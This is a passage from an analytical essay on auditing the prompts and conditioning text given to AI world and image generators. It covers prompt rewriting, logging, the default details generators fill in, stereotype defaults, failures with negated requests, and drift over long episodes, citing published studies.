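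Outputs from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave the same motto for a social media page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". A developer who uses several language models to get more varied world prompts may therefore gain less than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers look worse than they are. Answers to unrelated questions give a very low baseline, since any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. So they measured pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between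 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The repetition is real, but two to three times this higher baseline is much less dramatic than the original comparison suggests. Neither team had a usable set of human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows how much of the repetition is specific to models.

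Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers to a request for a metaphor about time, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the answers, they found one dominant idea and a long tail of less common ones. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, and some used more than one. Five models that tended to offer several metaphors to choose from produced much of the tail. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used a river.

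If world prompts follow the same pattern, requesting "a kitchen" 10,000 times would give mostly one sort of kitchen, with more variety when the model lists options before choosing. An audit of the prompts would easily reveal this, but some methods of measuring variety would hide it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings that ask for originality, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet instruction, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings of all the answers spread rose from about 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, meaning how many equally common ideas would give the same variety, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so the drop is hard to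 interpret. A developer who adds "be original" to the instructions could therefore report nearly three times the variety by one measure even though the prompts contain almost the same number of ideas.

### Searching and sorting a prompt set

The easiest way to examine a set of prompts is to search for words. Word search is exact and anyone can repeat it, but it misses other wordings. A search for "fire", for example, misses a prompt about a candlelit dinner that has an open flame but doesn't use the word. Word search also picks up prompts that mention a thing to exclude it. Google DeepMind's example prompt for the two axolotls contains the word "aquarium" because the writer didn't want one, and another example has a motorcyclist who "wears no helmet". A third, for an illustrated city street, describes how people should look "if people appear", so an auditor counting prompts with people in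 them has to decide whether to include it.

A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, handles differences in wording better, but it makes mistakes, which matter most for rare themes. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the 50 prompts in 10,000 that call for a child alone, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 45 correct prompts and about 100 wrong ones, so the count is nearly three times too high. Because prompts are text, a person can read all of the flagged ones in about an hour and remove the mistakes, but this doesn't recover the five prompts that the classifier missed.

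Deciding whether two prompts are really different is harder. NoveltyBench used a classifier to decide which answers were different, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. People would also have plenty of room to disagree about whether two 200-word world prompts with the same kitchen and a different cook are really different.

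Clustering sorts texts into groups without categories chosen in advance. An auditor might cluster the prompts to find out how many kinds of world the developer asked for, but the number depends heavily on the method. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to the same 2,150 metaphors, which Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and got 4, 5 and 42 groups. A language model that read the texts and named each comparison found 144. All of these counts are defensible, because the methods have different standards for treating two texts as the same. It is more useful to report the share of the largest group, along with the method and some examples. In this case, 90% of the metaphors contained a river, which a reader can check.

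An auditor can also use a language model as a judge, with written criteria such as "Does this prompt put a person near a hazard?" It handles negation and unusual wording far better than a keyword search. But if the same model wrote the prompts, it may well rate them as varied for the same reasons it wrote them that way. A high score for a prompt also doesn't guarantee anything about the output. In Google Cloud's *Strategic Imperative*, a workflow for improving prompts for the company's video model Veo, Gemini scores the written prompts, then the workflow renders them and compares the resulting videos in a separate step.

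With these tools an auditor can count how often the developer requested each theme and find which themes never came up. These counts are exact for the set, apart from labelling errors, because the auditor has every prompt. The auditor can also use them to estimate how likely a theme is in future prompts from the same process. If none of 10,000 independently written prompts mentions a wheelchair, the chance that a new prompt will mention one is probably below 3 in 10,000. This follows from the "rule of three", which gives 3/n as the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the chance of something that hasn't happened in n tries. Prompts in an archive aren't independent, so for them the limit is only a rough guide.

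A developer can act on the results of a prompt audit. If no prompt requests a wheelchair, the developer can easily add some that do. A theme missing from the prompts may still appear in the worlds, because the generator adds things that no prompt requested. The counts describe the generator's input only if it received the prompts as they appear in the file.

### Automatic rewriting

Many image and video products put a language model between the user and the generator. DALL-E 3, an image model that OpenAI released in 2023, made this routine. In ChatGPT, a language model turned the user's request into a longer prompt. OpenAI's API also rewrote prompts automatically and returned the new wording.

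OpenAI still revises prompts on one of its two routes for generating images. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a developer can call an image model such as GPT Image 2.5 directly or go through one of the company's general language models. On the second route, OpenAI says, the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", and the response includes the result in a field called revised_prompt.

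Google is less open about the rewritten prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to prompts by default for several versions of the image models Imagen 3 and 4. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes the same tool for Veo 2, where it can add camera movements, speech and sound effects. In both cases Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt was shorter than 30 words. Users can switch the rewriter off, though Google warns that this may reduce quality and make the output match the prompt less well.

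The term conditioning text will mean the text that the generator actually receives, after any rewriting, planning or addition by other models. Call it z, and let q(z) be the chance that a world rendered from z has some property. Then

prevalence = Σ_z p(z) q(z)

This is the formula from the previous section with z in place of the prompt x. It is usually easier to estimate, since z includes some details that x left out. As long as the prompt affects the world only through the conditioning text, I(W;Z) is at least as large as I(W;X). A reader can therefore learn at least as much about the worlds from the text the generator received as from the text the developer wrote.

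Suppose none of the kitchen prompts mentions fire, but the rewriter adds a pan on a lit gas hob to 8% of them for atmosphere. The generator renders a flame 90% of the time when the text calls for one and 3% of the time when it doesn't. Then 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.03, or about 10%, of the kitchens have a flame, the same as for generator B earlier. Someone who reads only the developer's prompts would miss the requests for fire in the conditioning text, which account for nearly three quarters of the flames.

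If the provider then updates the rewriter and it starts adding a lit hob to 20% of kitchens, the share with a flame doubles to about 20%, even though the developer's prompt file is unchanged.

Rewriting can also increase variety, by adding different details to two identical prompts, or reduce it, by giving every kitchen copper pans and morning light. Since the rewriter is itself a language model, with the tendencies that Jiang and colleagues measured, it seems more likely to reduce variety.

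### Pictures, plans and text sent during the run

In world generators, more than rewritten text comes between the user's prompt and the generator. Project Genie is the web app in which Google first offered Genie 3 to paying subscribers. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, describe how users can have Nano Banana Pro, an image model, draw a preview of the world, edit it, and then step into it. The picture settles many details that the text left open, such as the colour of the front door and whether the hob is lit. Users can also build on the prompts of other people's worlds.

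Rivas and colleagues acknowledge that the generator doesn't always follow the picture closely, but pictures are useful to an auditor because they are quick to look at. At five seconds each, an auditor can look at 10,000 opening pictures in about 14 hours, while watching 10,000 two-minute episodes would take 333 hours. The opening picture doesn't show any part of the world that is out of view at the start.

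Some of the example prompts for Genie 4 also depend on a reference image. One is an instruction to use the image as the exact first frame, with the same floating platform and the same man playing the saxophone. That prompt describes its image in some detail, but a prompt that consisted only of "make this place explorable" would be useless to an auditor without the picture.

Runway gives the fullest account of what reaches a world generator at each step. In GWM Worlds 2, the persistent description and first frame stay available throughout the session. Camera movements and timed actions apply only for their duration, and older frames drop out as new ones arrive.

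Users of Runway's demo rarely write all of this themselves. A user types a line such as "third person perspective dirt bike in a snowy landscape", and the system generates a first frame, drafts the full description and writes a set of actions, each tied to a key. The user can edit everything before starting. If a developer made 10,000 worlds this way and gave an auditor only the opening lines, the auditor would have a small fraction of the text the generator received.

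Pressing W might also send the generator the sentence "The character moves forward", and a mouse click might send "The character throws a ball", even if neither the opening line nor the description mentions a ball. In another of Runway's demonstrations, an AI agent controlled both an adventurer in a castle and the castle itself, and its actions included a gust of wind, torches going out and masonry crumbling. A safety auditor would look for hazards like falling masonry, and this one came from text sent during the run.

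Runway finds that quality is better when all the actions are scripted in advance, because the text can then describe whatever becomes visible when the camera turns. In live play, the generator has to fill in those details. An audit of the conditioning text therefore probably covers more of the world when the actions are scripted than when an agent can move freely.

Google DeepMind reveals much less and doesn't show what Gemini passes to Genie 4 after interpreting a prompt. The interpretation may change little in a long prompt, but the fourteen-word prompt about an audience member at the Royal Opera House leaves nearly everything to be decided. Readers can't tell from the text alone how much of that Gemini decides and how much Genie 4 does.

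The company is more specific about a robotics demonstration, in which Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Gemini model, writes a detailed plan for completing a task and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders. These captions could matter a lot if someone used such a simulation to test a robot. If a caption describes the gripper lifting the cup, the generator may render a lifted cup even where the robot's own movements would have knocked it over. An auditor who had only the opening prompt could not tell that this had happened.

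### What to log

It makes sense to log and audit every string and image that reaches the generator, including those that arrive during the run. The original prompts are also worth keeping, because comparing them with the text the generator receives shows how the rewriter changes them.

| What reaches the generator | Who or what supplies it | What the original prompt file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the world | A person or language model, often with another model rewriting it | The version before rewriting |
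| First frame, reference image or opening video | An image model, a user's upload or an earlier run | At most a description of it |
| Settings, such as whether people may appear | The developer or the provider's defaults | Nothing |
| Timed actions, captions and live edits | A user, an agent or a planning model | Nothing |

An audit of prompts can miss settings that change the output. Google's documentation for Veo lists one parameter for things the video should not contain and another for people, which allows only adults by default. If a world generator had the same default and enforced it, the 50 prompts calling for a child alone would produce no children.

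The log can be a manageable size. An agent that acts once a second sends 120 action strings in a two-minute episode, or 1.2 million over 10,000 episodes. Most will be the same few phrases tied to keys, so an auditor can list the distinct phrases with their counts. Every occurrence of a rare phrase, such as one about crumbling masonry, is worth finding, along with the time it arrived.

Developers who run the generator on their own hardware can keep such a log of whatever goes in. Customers of a hosted service see only the text the provider returns, and Veo 2 and Imagen return none for a long prompt. If the service allows it, customers can turn off the provider's rewriter and expand their prompts beforehand with their own language model. They then know exactly what they sent, though a planning model inside the service may still add to it.

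A complete log shows changes in the rewriter or the planner as changes in the text, even when the prompts stay the same. For example, a developer can compare the number of lit hobs in the log before and after an update. The log also strengthens the guarantee from the previous section. If the generator and the agent stay the same, the distribution of worlds can't change by more than the distribution of conditioning text, even if the models that write that text have changed.

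The text sent during a run is harder to audit in advance because some of it depends on what has already happened. For example, a planner that reacts to a fallen cup writes its next caption after the cup has fallen. The developer can't read that caption beforehand, and so loses one of the main advantages of a prompt audit, which is removing bad prompts before paying to generate frames. Reading the text afterwards is still much quicker than watching the video.

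There may also be inputs that are neither text nor pictures. Gemini Omni has a part in Genie 4's worlds, for example, but Google DeepMind doesn't say what form its contribution takes. If it arrives as numbers inside the model, a log of text and images will miss it. Even a complete log records only the generator's inputs. For the opera-house prompt, it might show that Gemini added ushers and red velvet seats, but it would not show a handbag that Genie 4 added to the stairs without any text calling for it.

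## Detail the generator adds or leaves out

The handbag on the opera-house stairs is an unprompted detail, something in a rendered world that the prompt neither states nor implies. Generators also omit requested details or render them incorrectly. Both kinds of error affect q(x), the chance that a prompt leads to a given property, and someone who reads only the prompts has to guess how often each one happens.

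Researchers have measured these errors mostly in image models, because a still picture is much quicker to check than a video. The results apply fairly directly to products like Project Genie, where an image model draws the opening view. They are only an analogy for the rest of an episode, but probably a good one, since video models also learn from captioned footage.

### What a short prompt leaves open

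The prompt "A family kitchen on a weekday morning, with sunlight on the table and a pan on the hob" has eighteen words. Most readers will picture a kitchen straight away, but the details they picture come mostly from their own memories of kitchens.

| What the prompt leaves open | Some possibilities |
|---|---|
| Who is present | Nobody, a parent making lunch, a toddler on the floor, a dog |
| Objects | Knives on the counter, a laptop by the sink, a box of medicine |
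| Condition | Spotless or filthy, new or falling apart, a wet floor |
| Time | Seven o'clock or eleven, winter or summer, this decade or the 1970s |
| Hazards | The hob on or off, the pan handle over the edge, a cable across the floor |
| Out of view | The contents of the cupboards, the hallway, the back garden |

An eighteen-word prompt can't specify all this. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that written English carries about one bit per letter, which gives this prompt roughly 70 bits. Specifying where 30 objects go in a kitchen, with 32 possible positions for each, takes 150 bits, not counting their colours or what is in the cupboards. Real kitchens are more predictable, since kettles tend to stand near sockets, so they take fewer bits. But the generator has to supply that knowledge, because the prompt doesn't contain it.

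Researchers sometimes leave details out of prompts on purpose. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to write prompts of 5 to 40 words that leave several attributes open, such as a person's age, the number of people, the viewpoint or the time of day. The language model also has to list what it left open. A prompt auditor could make similar lists and report, for example, that 9,400 of 10,000 prompts never state whether anyone is in the room. The auditor would then know how often prompts leave out a detail, but not how the generator fills it in.

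### Where the defaults come from

When a prompt leaves a detail open, image models often fill it in the same way every time. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) took 100 everyday concepts, such as a cookie or a suitcase, and had a language model write questions about details that prompts usually leave open, such as the cookie's shape. Each concept had six prompts, three ordinary and three odd, like a cookie in a volcano crater. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of 12 models, 720,000 in all, and GPT-4o answered the questions about the images. In a check on 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of three human raters 90% of the time.

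An answer counted as a default when it covered at least 80% of the images. Depending on the model, between 39% and 56% of the concept-and-question pairs had a default, even though half of the prompts put the object somewhere unusual. For example, 98% of the cookies in one case were round. FLUX.1-dev, one of the newer models tested, consistently drew "a princess at a children's party" as white, with a dress and a tiara.

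Rassin and colleagues traced the defaults to training captions. People who write captions tend to skip whatever seems obvious, so they write "banana" for a yellow banana and mention the colour only when it is green. A model that learns from these captions will draw a yellow banana when the prompt says only "banana". To test this, the researchers searched the training data of three Stable Diffusion models (a family of openly released image generators) for captions that name a concept without specifying an attribute such as colour. They then compared the real images with images the models generated from the same captions. The average total variation distance between the attribute's distributions in the two sets was only 10 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 or 18 for new prompts.

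Someone with access to the training images could therefore predict many defaults without generating anything, with a typical error of up to about 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough to guess that most tables will be wooden, but not to predict a hazard that appears in 1% of kitchens. Companies also rarely release the footage they train world generators on.

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *DIMCIM*. They trained an image model on 12 million captioned web images and scored how strongly each attribute dominated, first in the training images and then in the model's images when the prompt didn't specify it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, with some exceptions. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the training images, but the model hardly ever drew one by default.

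In one comparison, models drew mostly wooden tables and passenger planes by default, but some could easily draw glass tables and military planes when prompted. Showing that a generator can render a glass table is therefore poor evidence of how often it will do so by default.

Copying the training captions doesn't explain everything, because a model can produce a narrower range of outputs than its training data contains. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one reason with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small model on four groups of points that stood for white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats, always with the full label, such as "white dog". Then they gave it the prompt "cat". A good answer would mix black and white cats in the right proportions, so the model has to know how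 common each is.

Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from random noise and clean it up in small steps. They learn which way to push a noisy picture at each step. When the toy model combined the push towards black cats with the push towards white cats, it produced points in between, equivalent to grey cats, which had never appeared in training. The effect was much stronger with guidance, a common setting that exaggerates the prompt's influence. At a guidance strength of 3, the effective number of kinds of cat was 1.03, compared with 1.82 in the training data.

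Stronger guidance also strengthens defaults in real image models. When Teotia and colleagues raised guidance from 2 to 7.5 in one model, the model drew requested attributes more reliably but varied unspecified ones less. The drop in variation was small, from 0.839 to 0.802 on a scale where 1 means a perfect balance between attributes. Still, a developer could make a change like this with a single setting, without editing any prompt.

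Faster versions of a model can also have different defaults. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared accelerated versions of image models with a reference, using 64 seeds for each of 32 prompts that name an occupation. One version, Turbo, exaggerated the reference's gender skew and shifted the distribution of skin tones by about 11 points. For another, Lightning, neither change was distinguishable from zero. A world generator has to produce perhaps 24 frames a second, so its developer has strong reasons to use similar methods to speed it up.

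World generators also show signs of having defaults. A Google DeepMind prompt for turning an illustrated street into a Genie 4 world includes the sentence "Not all cars should be taxis" and an instruction that any people must not all look identical. Presumably someone added these instructions after a render filled the street with taxis and identical pedestrians.

### Defaults about people

When a prompt mentions only a nurse, a mover or a bride, the generator has to supply a sex, an age and a skin colour. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared images from prompts that leave out such details with images from prompts that state them. They used two existing collections of human-written stereotypes to make three prompts for each scene. The neutral prompt might describe a person sprinting on a track, while the other two add the stereotypical attribute or its opposite, here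 "Black" or "White". They generated three images from each prompt with Qwen-Image, an openly released model, and used another model to judge which attribute each image showed.

With neutral prompts, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. A second, more cautious judge found 37% and 3.5%. The stereotype rates are high partly because the researchers kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes where neutral images from Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. Before that selection, only about a third of the candidates leaned that way.

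More surprisingly, explicit requests often failed. In scenes where all three neutral images had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype 97% of the time when the prompt asked for it. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the model drew the opposite 54% of the time and the stereotype 31% of the time. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image the researchers sampled. Stable Diffusion 3, which they hadn't used to choose the scenes, showed the same pattern.

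An auditor who only counts words in the prompts would misjudge what the images show. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts about movers, half specifying a man and half a woman, and the average rates for strong defaults apply. The word count would be evenly split, but about 640 images would show men (485 from the prompts for men and 155 from the prompts for women), about 270 would show women, and the rest would be unclear.

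### Longer prompts and less varied worlds

Developers can shrink the gaps by writing more into each prompt, but the outputs then vary less. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) built LPD-Bench, a set of 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words on 25 themes such as food, sport and architecture. They generated images with six seeds per prompt and measured how different the six were, both for the full prompt and for shortened versions, such as the first sentence or the first three sentences. In all four models they tested, longer prompts gave more similar images. Variety fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

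The measure gives an effective number of different images, from 1 if all six are identical to 6 if they have nothing in common. The table shows the results for the full prompts, along with a score out of 100 for how well the images matched the text.

| Model | Match with the prompt | Effective number of different images, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 76 | 1.92 |
| CogView4 | 80 | 1.50 |
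| FLUX.1 Krea | 84 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-Image | 87 | 1.32 |

Qwen-Image followed the prompts best and varied least, but better prompt-following didn't always go with less variation. CogView4 varied less than FLUX.1 Krea while following prompts less well. The scores also depend on the image features used to measure similarity. With a different set of features, Qwen-Image scored 1.73 and was still the least varied of the four.

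Much of this loss of variety is intended. If the prompt describes an emerald gown, every image should have one. But Ruan and colleagues noticed that the images also grew more alike in details the long prompt didn't mention, such as hairstyles and backgrounds. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, found a possible cause inside recent image models. Very early in generation, the average value of some internal features becomes nearly the same for every seed, which leaves little room for the images to diverge later.

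In a kitchen scene, a long description of the tiles, curtains and light might also determine whether the hob is lit, without mentioning it. A developer who rendered the prompt with ten seeds and saw no flame could be fairly confident that it produces an unlit hob, but someone who only read the prompt would still not know this.

Zhang, Courville and colleagues found the same trend with older models and shorter prompts. Variety fell as they added words, then levelled off at about 30 words for most models. Outputs also matched the prompt less closely as it got longer, and the researchers suggest that variety stops falling because the models no longer follow all the constraints. The second half of a 200-word prompt may therefore be a weaker guide to the generated world than the first sentence.

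Ruan and colleagues offer a proof that extra detail can only reduce the entropy of the output or leave it unchanged. That holds on average over the details someone might add, but a particular detail can increase entropy. If "a city street" gives mostly taxis, then "a city street with many kinds of vehicle" will probably give a wider range of streets. So an auditor can't use a prompt's length to measure how tightly it constrains the world.

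The trade-off between predictability and variety applies when a developer renders one prompt many times. A developer who wants 10,000 varied kitchens can write 10,000 long, different prompts and render each once. Zhang, Courville and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model expand each short caption into many different, longer ones. The resulting images varied more than real photographs that matched the same caption, although they matched the original caption less closely.

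This approach raises the prompt share by moving variety from the seed into the text, where an auditor can read it. It is probably the best thing a developer can do to make a prompt audit informative. The language model may still repeat certain details, such as putting copper pans in 10,000 kitchens, though an audit can detect that. The generator also still fills in whatever the longer prompts omit with its own defaults, which an audit of the prompts can't detect.

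### Requests that go wrong

The generator may also misplace things that the prompt mentions. Ruan and colleagues turned each long prompt into yes-or-no questions and had a vision model answer them from the images. Qwen-Image scored 95 out of 100 on questions about content but only 78 on questions about spatial arrangement. The other three models also scored lowest on arrangement. An auditor can therefore rely on a prompt more for whether there is a pan than for whether it is at the back of the hob. This matters for safety because the same pan is a hazard if its handle sticks out over the edge.

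Attributes can also end up on the wrong object, so a prompt for a red kettle next to a white fridge may produce a white kettle next to a red fridge. Prompt writers seem to expect trouble with counts and positions. Google DeepMind's river prompt gives the number of axolotls twice, at the beginning and the end, and its station prompt repeats several times that the red train is on the nearest track. The company's Genie 4 page doesn't report how often the model gets counts or positions right.

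The best recent evidence on prompt-following concerns things that a prompt mentions but that shouldn't appear in the picture. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image systems on 698 prompts of four kinds.

- Some rule the thing out, as in a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene".
- Some put it in a person's thoughts, as when a woman at a station imagines a dead friend arriving.
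- Some use it as a comparison, as in "His vest is as green as a cucumber."
- Some hide it from view, as with gingerbread men inside a closed jar.

Between 41% and 73% of each system's images showed something in a way the prompt didn't call for. One model put a cucumber on a man's head. These rates are higher than for ordinary prompts because, for three of the four kinds of prompt, the researchers kept only those on which an earlier image model had failed at least once. They also ran 397 prompts written by real users and selected by wording alone. On these, the average rates across systems were 60% for exclusions, 51% for thoughts, 28% for comparisons and 80% for hidden things. An AI judge labelled these images, and its labels agreed well, but not perfectly, with people's.

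Commercial systems have improved most at leaving out what a prompt excludes. On the 698 test prompts, they drew the forbidden thing in at most 12% of images, while the open models did so in 34% to 64%. When the researchers replaced the forbidden word with a blank, the open models drew the thing less than 5% of the time. So for these models, writing "no horse" made a horse several times more likely than not mentioning horses.

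This result suggests that simply auditing prompts could mislead a developer. Suppose a developer worried about fire adds "no open flame" to 200 kitchen prompts. If the generator draws flames in 2% of kitchens when the prompt doesn't mention them, about 4 of those worlds would have had one without the addition. If it handled exclusions as badly as the best of the open image models, 68 would have one with the addition. The analogy is loose, because flames are more natural in a kitchen than horses are in a bathroom. Still, a developer should check a few renderings before adding a list of prohibitions to every prompt. Many of Google DeepMind's sample prompts end with such a list, like "no distant train, no sparse crowds".

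Huang and colleagues examined the internals of three of the open models to find out why they draw things that a prompt mentions but doesn't request. In these models, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word influences the picture. Words for a thing that the prompt only mentions got 83% to 90% as much attention as the same words in a prompt that requests the thing. Words that should keep the thing out of the picture, such as "no" or "imagines", got less attention than ordinary words.

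Automatic rewriting doesn't reliably solve the problem. A rewriter from the company Ideogram often deleted any mention of the unwanted thing, and this worked. The Qwen-Image rewriter usually kept the word and stated clearly that the thing should be absent, which raised Qwen-Image's failure rate on the researchers' exclusion prompts from 64% to 81%. An auditor reading the rewritten prompts would have found the Qwen-Image rewriter's text more reassuring because it is so explicit.

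On the test prompts, every system showed things that should have been hidden in about half of the images or more, and Google's Nano Banana, a commercial system, did so in 95%. If a prompt for a household robot's training world mentions bleach in a closed cupboard and the generator puts the bottle on the counter, the world has a hazard that the writer had put out of reach. Teotia and colleagues found a related weakness with open and closed objects. Most of their models couldn't reliably draw a closed refrigerator, or an open one, on request, although they drew both when the prompt didn't specify. They also had trouble drawing a bed "without pillows".

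Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 often renders legible text only when the description supplies it, so most medicine bottles, warning signs and fuse boxes in its worlds will probably be unreadable. If a test checks whether an agent reads a label before acting, an auditor can count the prompts that give the wording of a label. That count is probably close to an upper limit on the number of worlds where the test makes sense.

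### Harmless prompts and harmful images

Content safety allows a fairly direct test of prompt audits, because software can score prompts and images separately. The classic example is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published it in 2022 in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, having collected the prompts by searching a public gallery for images related to subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. A standard toxicity classifier flagged only about 1.5% of the prompts, but when the researchers ran all of them through Stable Diffusion, automatic classifiers judged 39% of the images inappropriate. Blocking the flagged prompts would have left about 96% of the inappropriate images in place, even if every image from those prompts was inappropriate.

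The gap overstates the problem in two ways. The researchers chose prompts whose images were likely to be disturbing, so 39% is not a rate for ordinary use. The toxicity classifier was also built to spot abusive comments, and a description of a battlefield isn't abusive, even though any careful reader would expect blood in the picture. A modern language model told to predict the picture would surely flag far more than 1.5%.

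In a more recent test with better readers, Dai and colleagues showed each of their neutral prompts on its own to four language models, which had to label it as neutral, stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. Each model labelled between 74% and 89% of the prompts as neutral, and these labels were mostly correct, since the prompts don't mention the stereotyped attribute. Yet Qwen-Image drew the stereotype 52% of the time from the same prompts. Stereotypes are a milder harm than gore, but in both cases a check of the text can pass most prompts while the images show a consistent pattern that no prompt requested.

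Companies that run video services seem to accept this, because they check both prompts and outputs. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, a video model it released in 2025, describes these as separate safeguards. Classifiers can block a prompt before generation starts, and other tools can block the finished video. Google DeepMind says that it ran internal safety evaluations on Genie 4 before the preview and that the model has strict guardrails. It doesn't say how much it relies on prompt checks and how much on output checks, which would help an auditor most.

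A world generator's output is harder to check than a video service's, because the user sees each frame moments after the model produces it, leaving no finished video to inspect first. A developer using the generator to train an agent has more time, because they can check recordings before the agent learns from them.

Filters also change which worlds a generator produces. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests, mostly prompts about race, religion and profession. If a world generator refused prompts in the same pattern, those subjects would appear less often in its worlds than in the prompt file. Developers who record refusals can easily correct for this by removing the refused prompts from the audit.

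### Why better obedience doesn't settle it

Someone might reply that all these errors will fade as models improve. Image models follow prompts much better than they did a few years ago, and it seems an auditor could understand a generator from the text if it did exactly what the text requests.

The reply is largely right about requests that go wrong. The commercial systems' results on exclusions show progress, and there is no obvious reason counts and positions shouldn't improve too. Hidden things are a harder case, because the commercial systems did no better on them than the open ones.

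But following a prompt more closely doesn't guide a generator on details the prompt leaves out. Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts on four image models and scored how strongly the pictures showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt in 78% of its images and scored 3.22. GPT Image 2, a much newer model from OpenAI, matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images but scored 3.49, the highest of the four.

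Models that follow prompts more closely may even have stronger defaults. Rassin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between how often a model left out the requested object and how varied its outputs were. The dozen models they compared differ in many other ways, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other, but it fits the results for guidance and for Qwen-Image.

A better planner could help by filling gaps in the prompt with sensible, varied details before rendering starts. An auditor with a complete log could then read those details in the conditioning text. But even a very long text would leave some details out, and the generator would still have to fill them in.

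In the lone-child example, following requests more reliably would barely change how often a lone child appears. A generator that followed 80% of the requests for one put a lone child in about 2.4% of worlds. If it followed every request and nothing else changed, the figure would rise only to about 2.5%, and four out of five of those children would still be in worlds whose prompts never mentioned one.

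## How a world departs from its prompt during a long episode

Counting the worlds with a lone child means treating each world's contents as fixed, but an agent in training may spend minutes in one world, and the world's contents change during that time. Google DeepMind lists this among Genie 4's limits, saying that visual details can drift and that an object may be gone when the camera looks away and then back. The company says the problem is more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex edits to the prompt, and when the user moves around the scene. It doesn't say how often any of this happens.

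Drift here means a change in a world's content or appearance during an episode that neither a prompt nor an action called for. Researchers mostly use the word to mean a decline in picture quality. Auditors need the wider sense because a world can stay sharp and attractive while its contents change.

### Errors in the generator's own frames

Each new chunk of frames depends on earlier ones, so a mistake in one chunk becomes part of the input to the next. If the generator renders a white kitchen wall slightly too yellow, it has to match that wall in the next frames and may make it a little yellower.

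The evidence suggests that many errors point the same way, so they don't partly cancel as errors in random directions would. *LongForcing* (2026), a paper from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, compares the internal features of 20 videos late in a run with those of their early frames. The gap grew as the runs went on, and the features of different videos shifted in a shared direction. On screen, the shift appeared as over-saturated colours and harsh fine texture. A kitchen and a mountain valley may therefore go wrong in much the same way, and because the cause lies in the generator, reading the prompts would not reveal it.

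A world departs from its prompt partly because developers typically train fast video generators on clips of about five seconds, then run them for minutes. Nothing in training penalises a fault that first appears at second 40. *LongForcing* also proves that a long run can be wrong even when every short stretch of it is right.

Suppose a front door is red in half of all worlds and blue in the other half. The camera looks at the door, points at the sky for a minute, and looks back. One generator always keeps the door's colour, and another always switches it. Someone who watches only five-second clips can't tell the generators apart, because both show red doors half the time and blue doors half the time.

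*Grounded Forcing* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of error. Each frame carries a number that marks its position in time, and in a long run these numbers exceed the highest one used in training. The model then miscalculates how much weight to give each earlier frame, and the picture starts to jitter and break up. *Grounded Forcing* renumbers the recent frames so that they always stay within that range.

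### Frames that drop out of the context

The memory needed to take every earlier frame into account grows with the length of the run, so a generator works from a limited set. *Learning-to-Memorize* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 21 compressed frames, about five seconds of video.

The simplest rule is to discard the oldest frames first. The opening frames establish who the characters are and how the place is laid out, and once they are gone, they have no direct influence on later frames. A character may then turn into someone else, or the background may change. Chen, Bai and colleagues call this semantic forgetting. The Oasis player who looked at the sky and then looked down at a new world experienced an extreme version of it.

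Many developers therefore keep the opening frames permanently. This helps keep the picture stable, but it ties the video to a scene that may be long out of date. In one of Chen, Bai and colleagues' examples, a video begins with a man, and later instructions add the Hulk and a silver dragon. A generator that kept its first frame repeatedly returned to the man and didn't preserve the Hulk and the dragon. Zhu and colleagues tested a video where the sun moves across the sky. When they fixed the set of retained frames, the sun jumped back towards earlier positions, and some frames had two suns.

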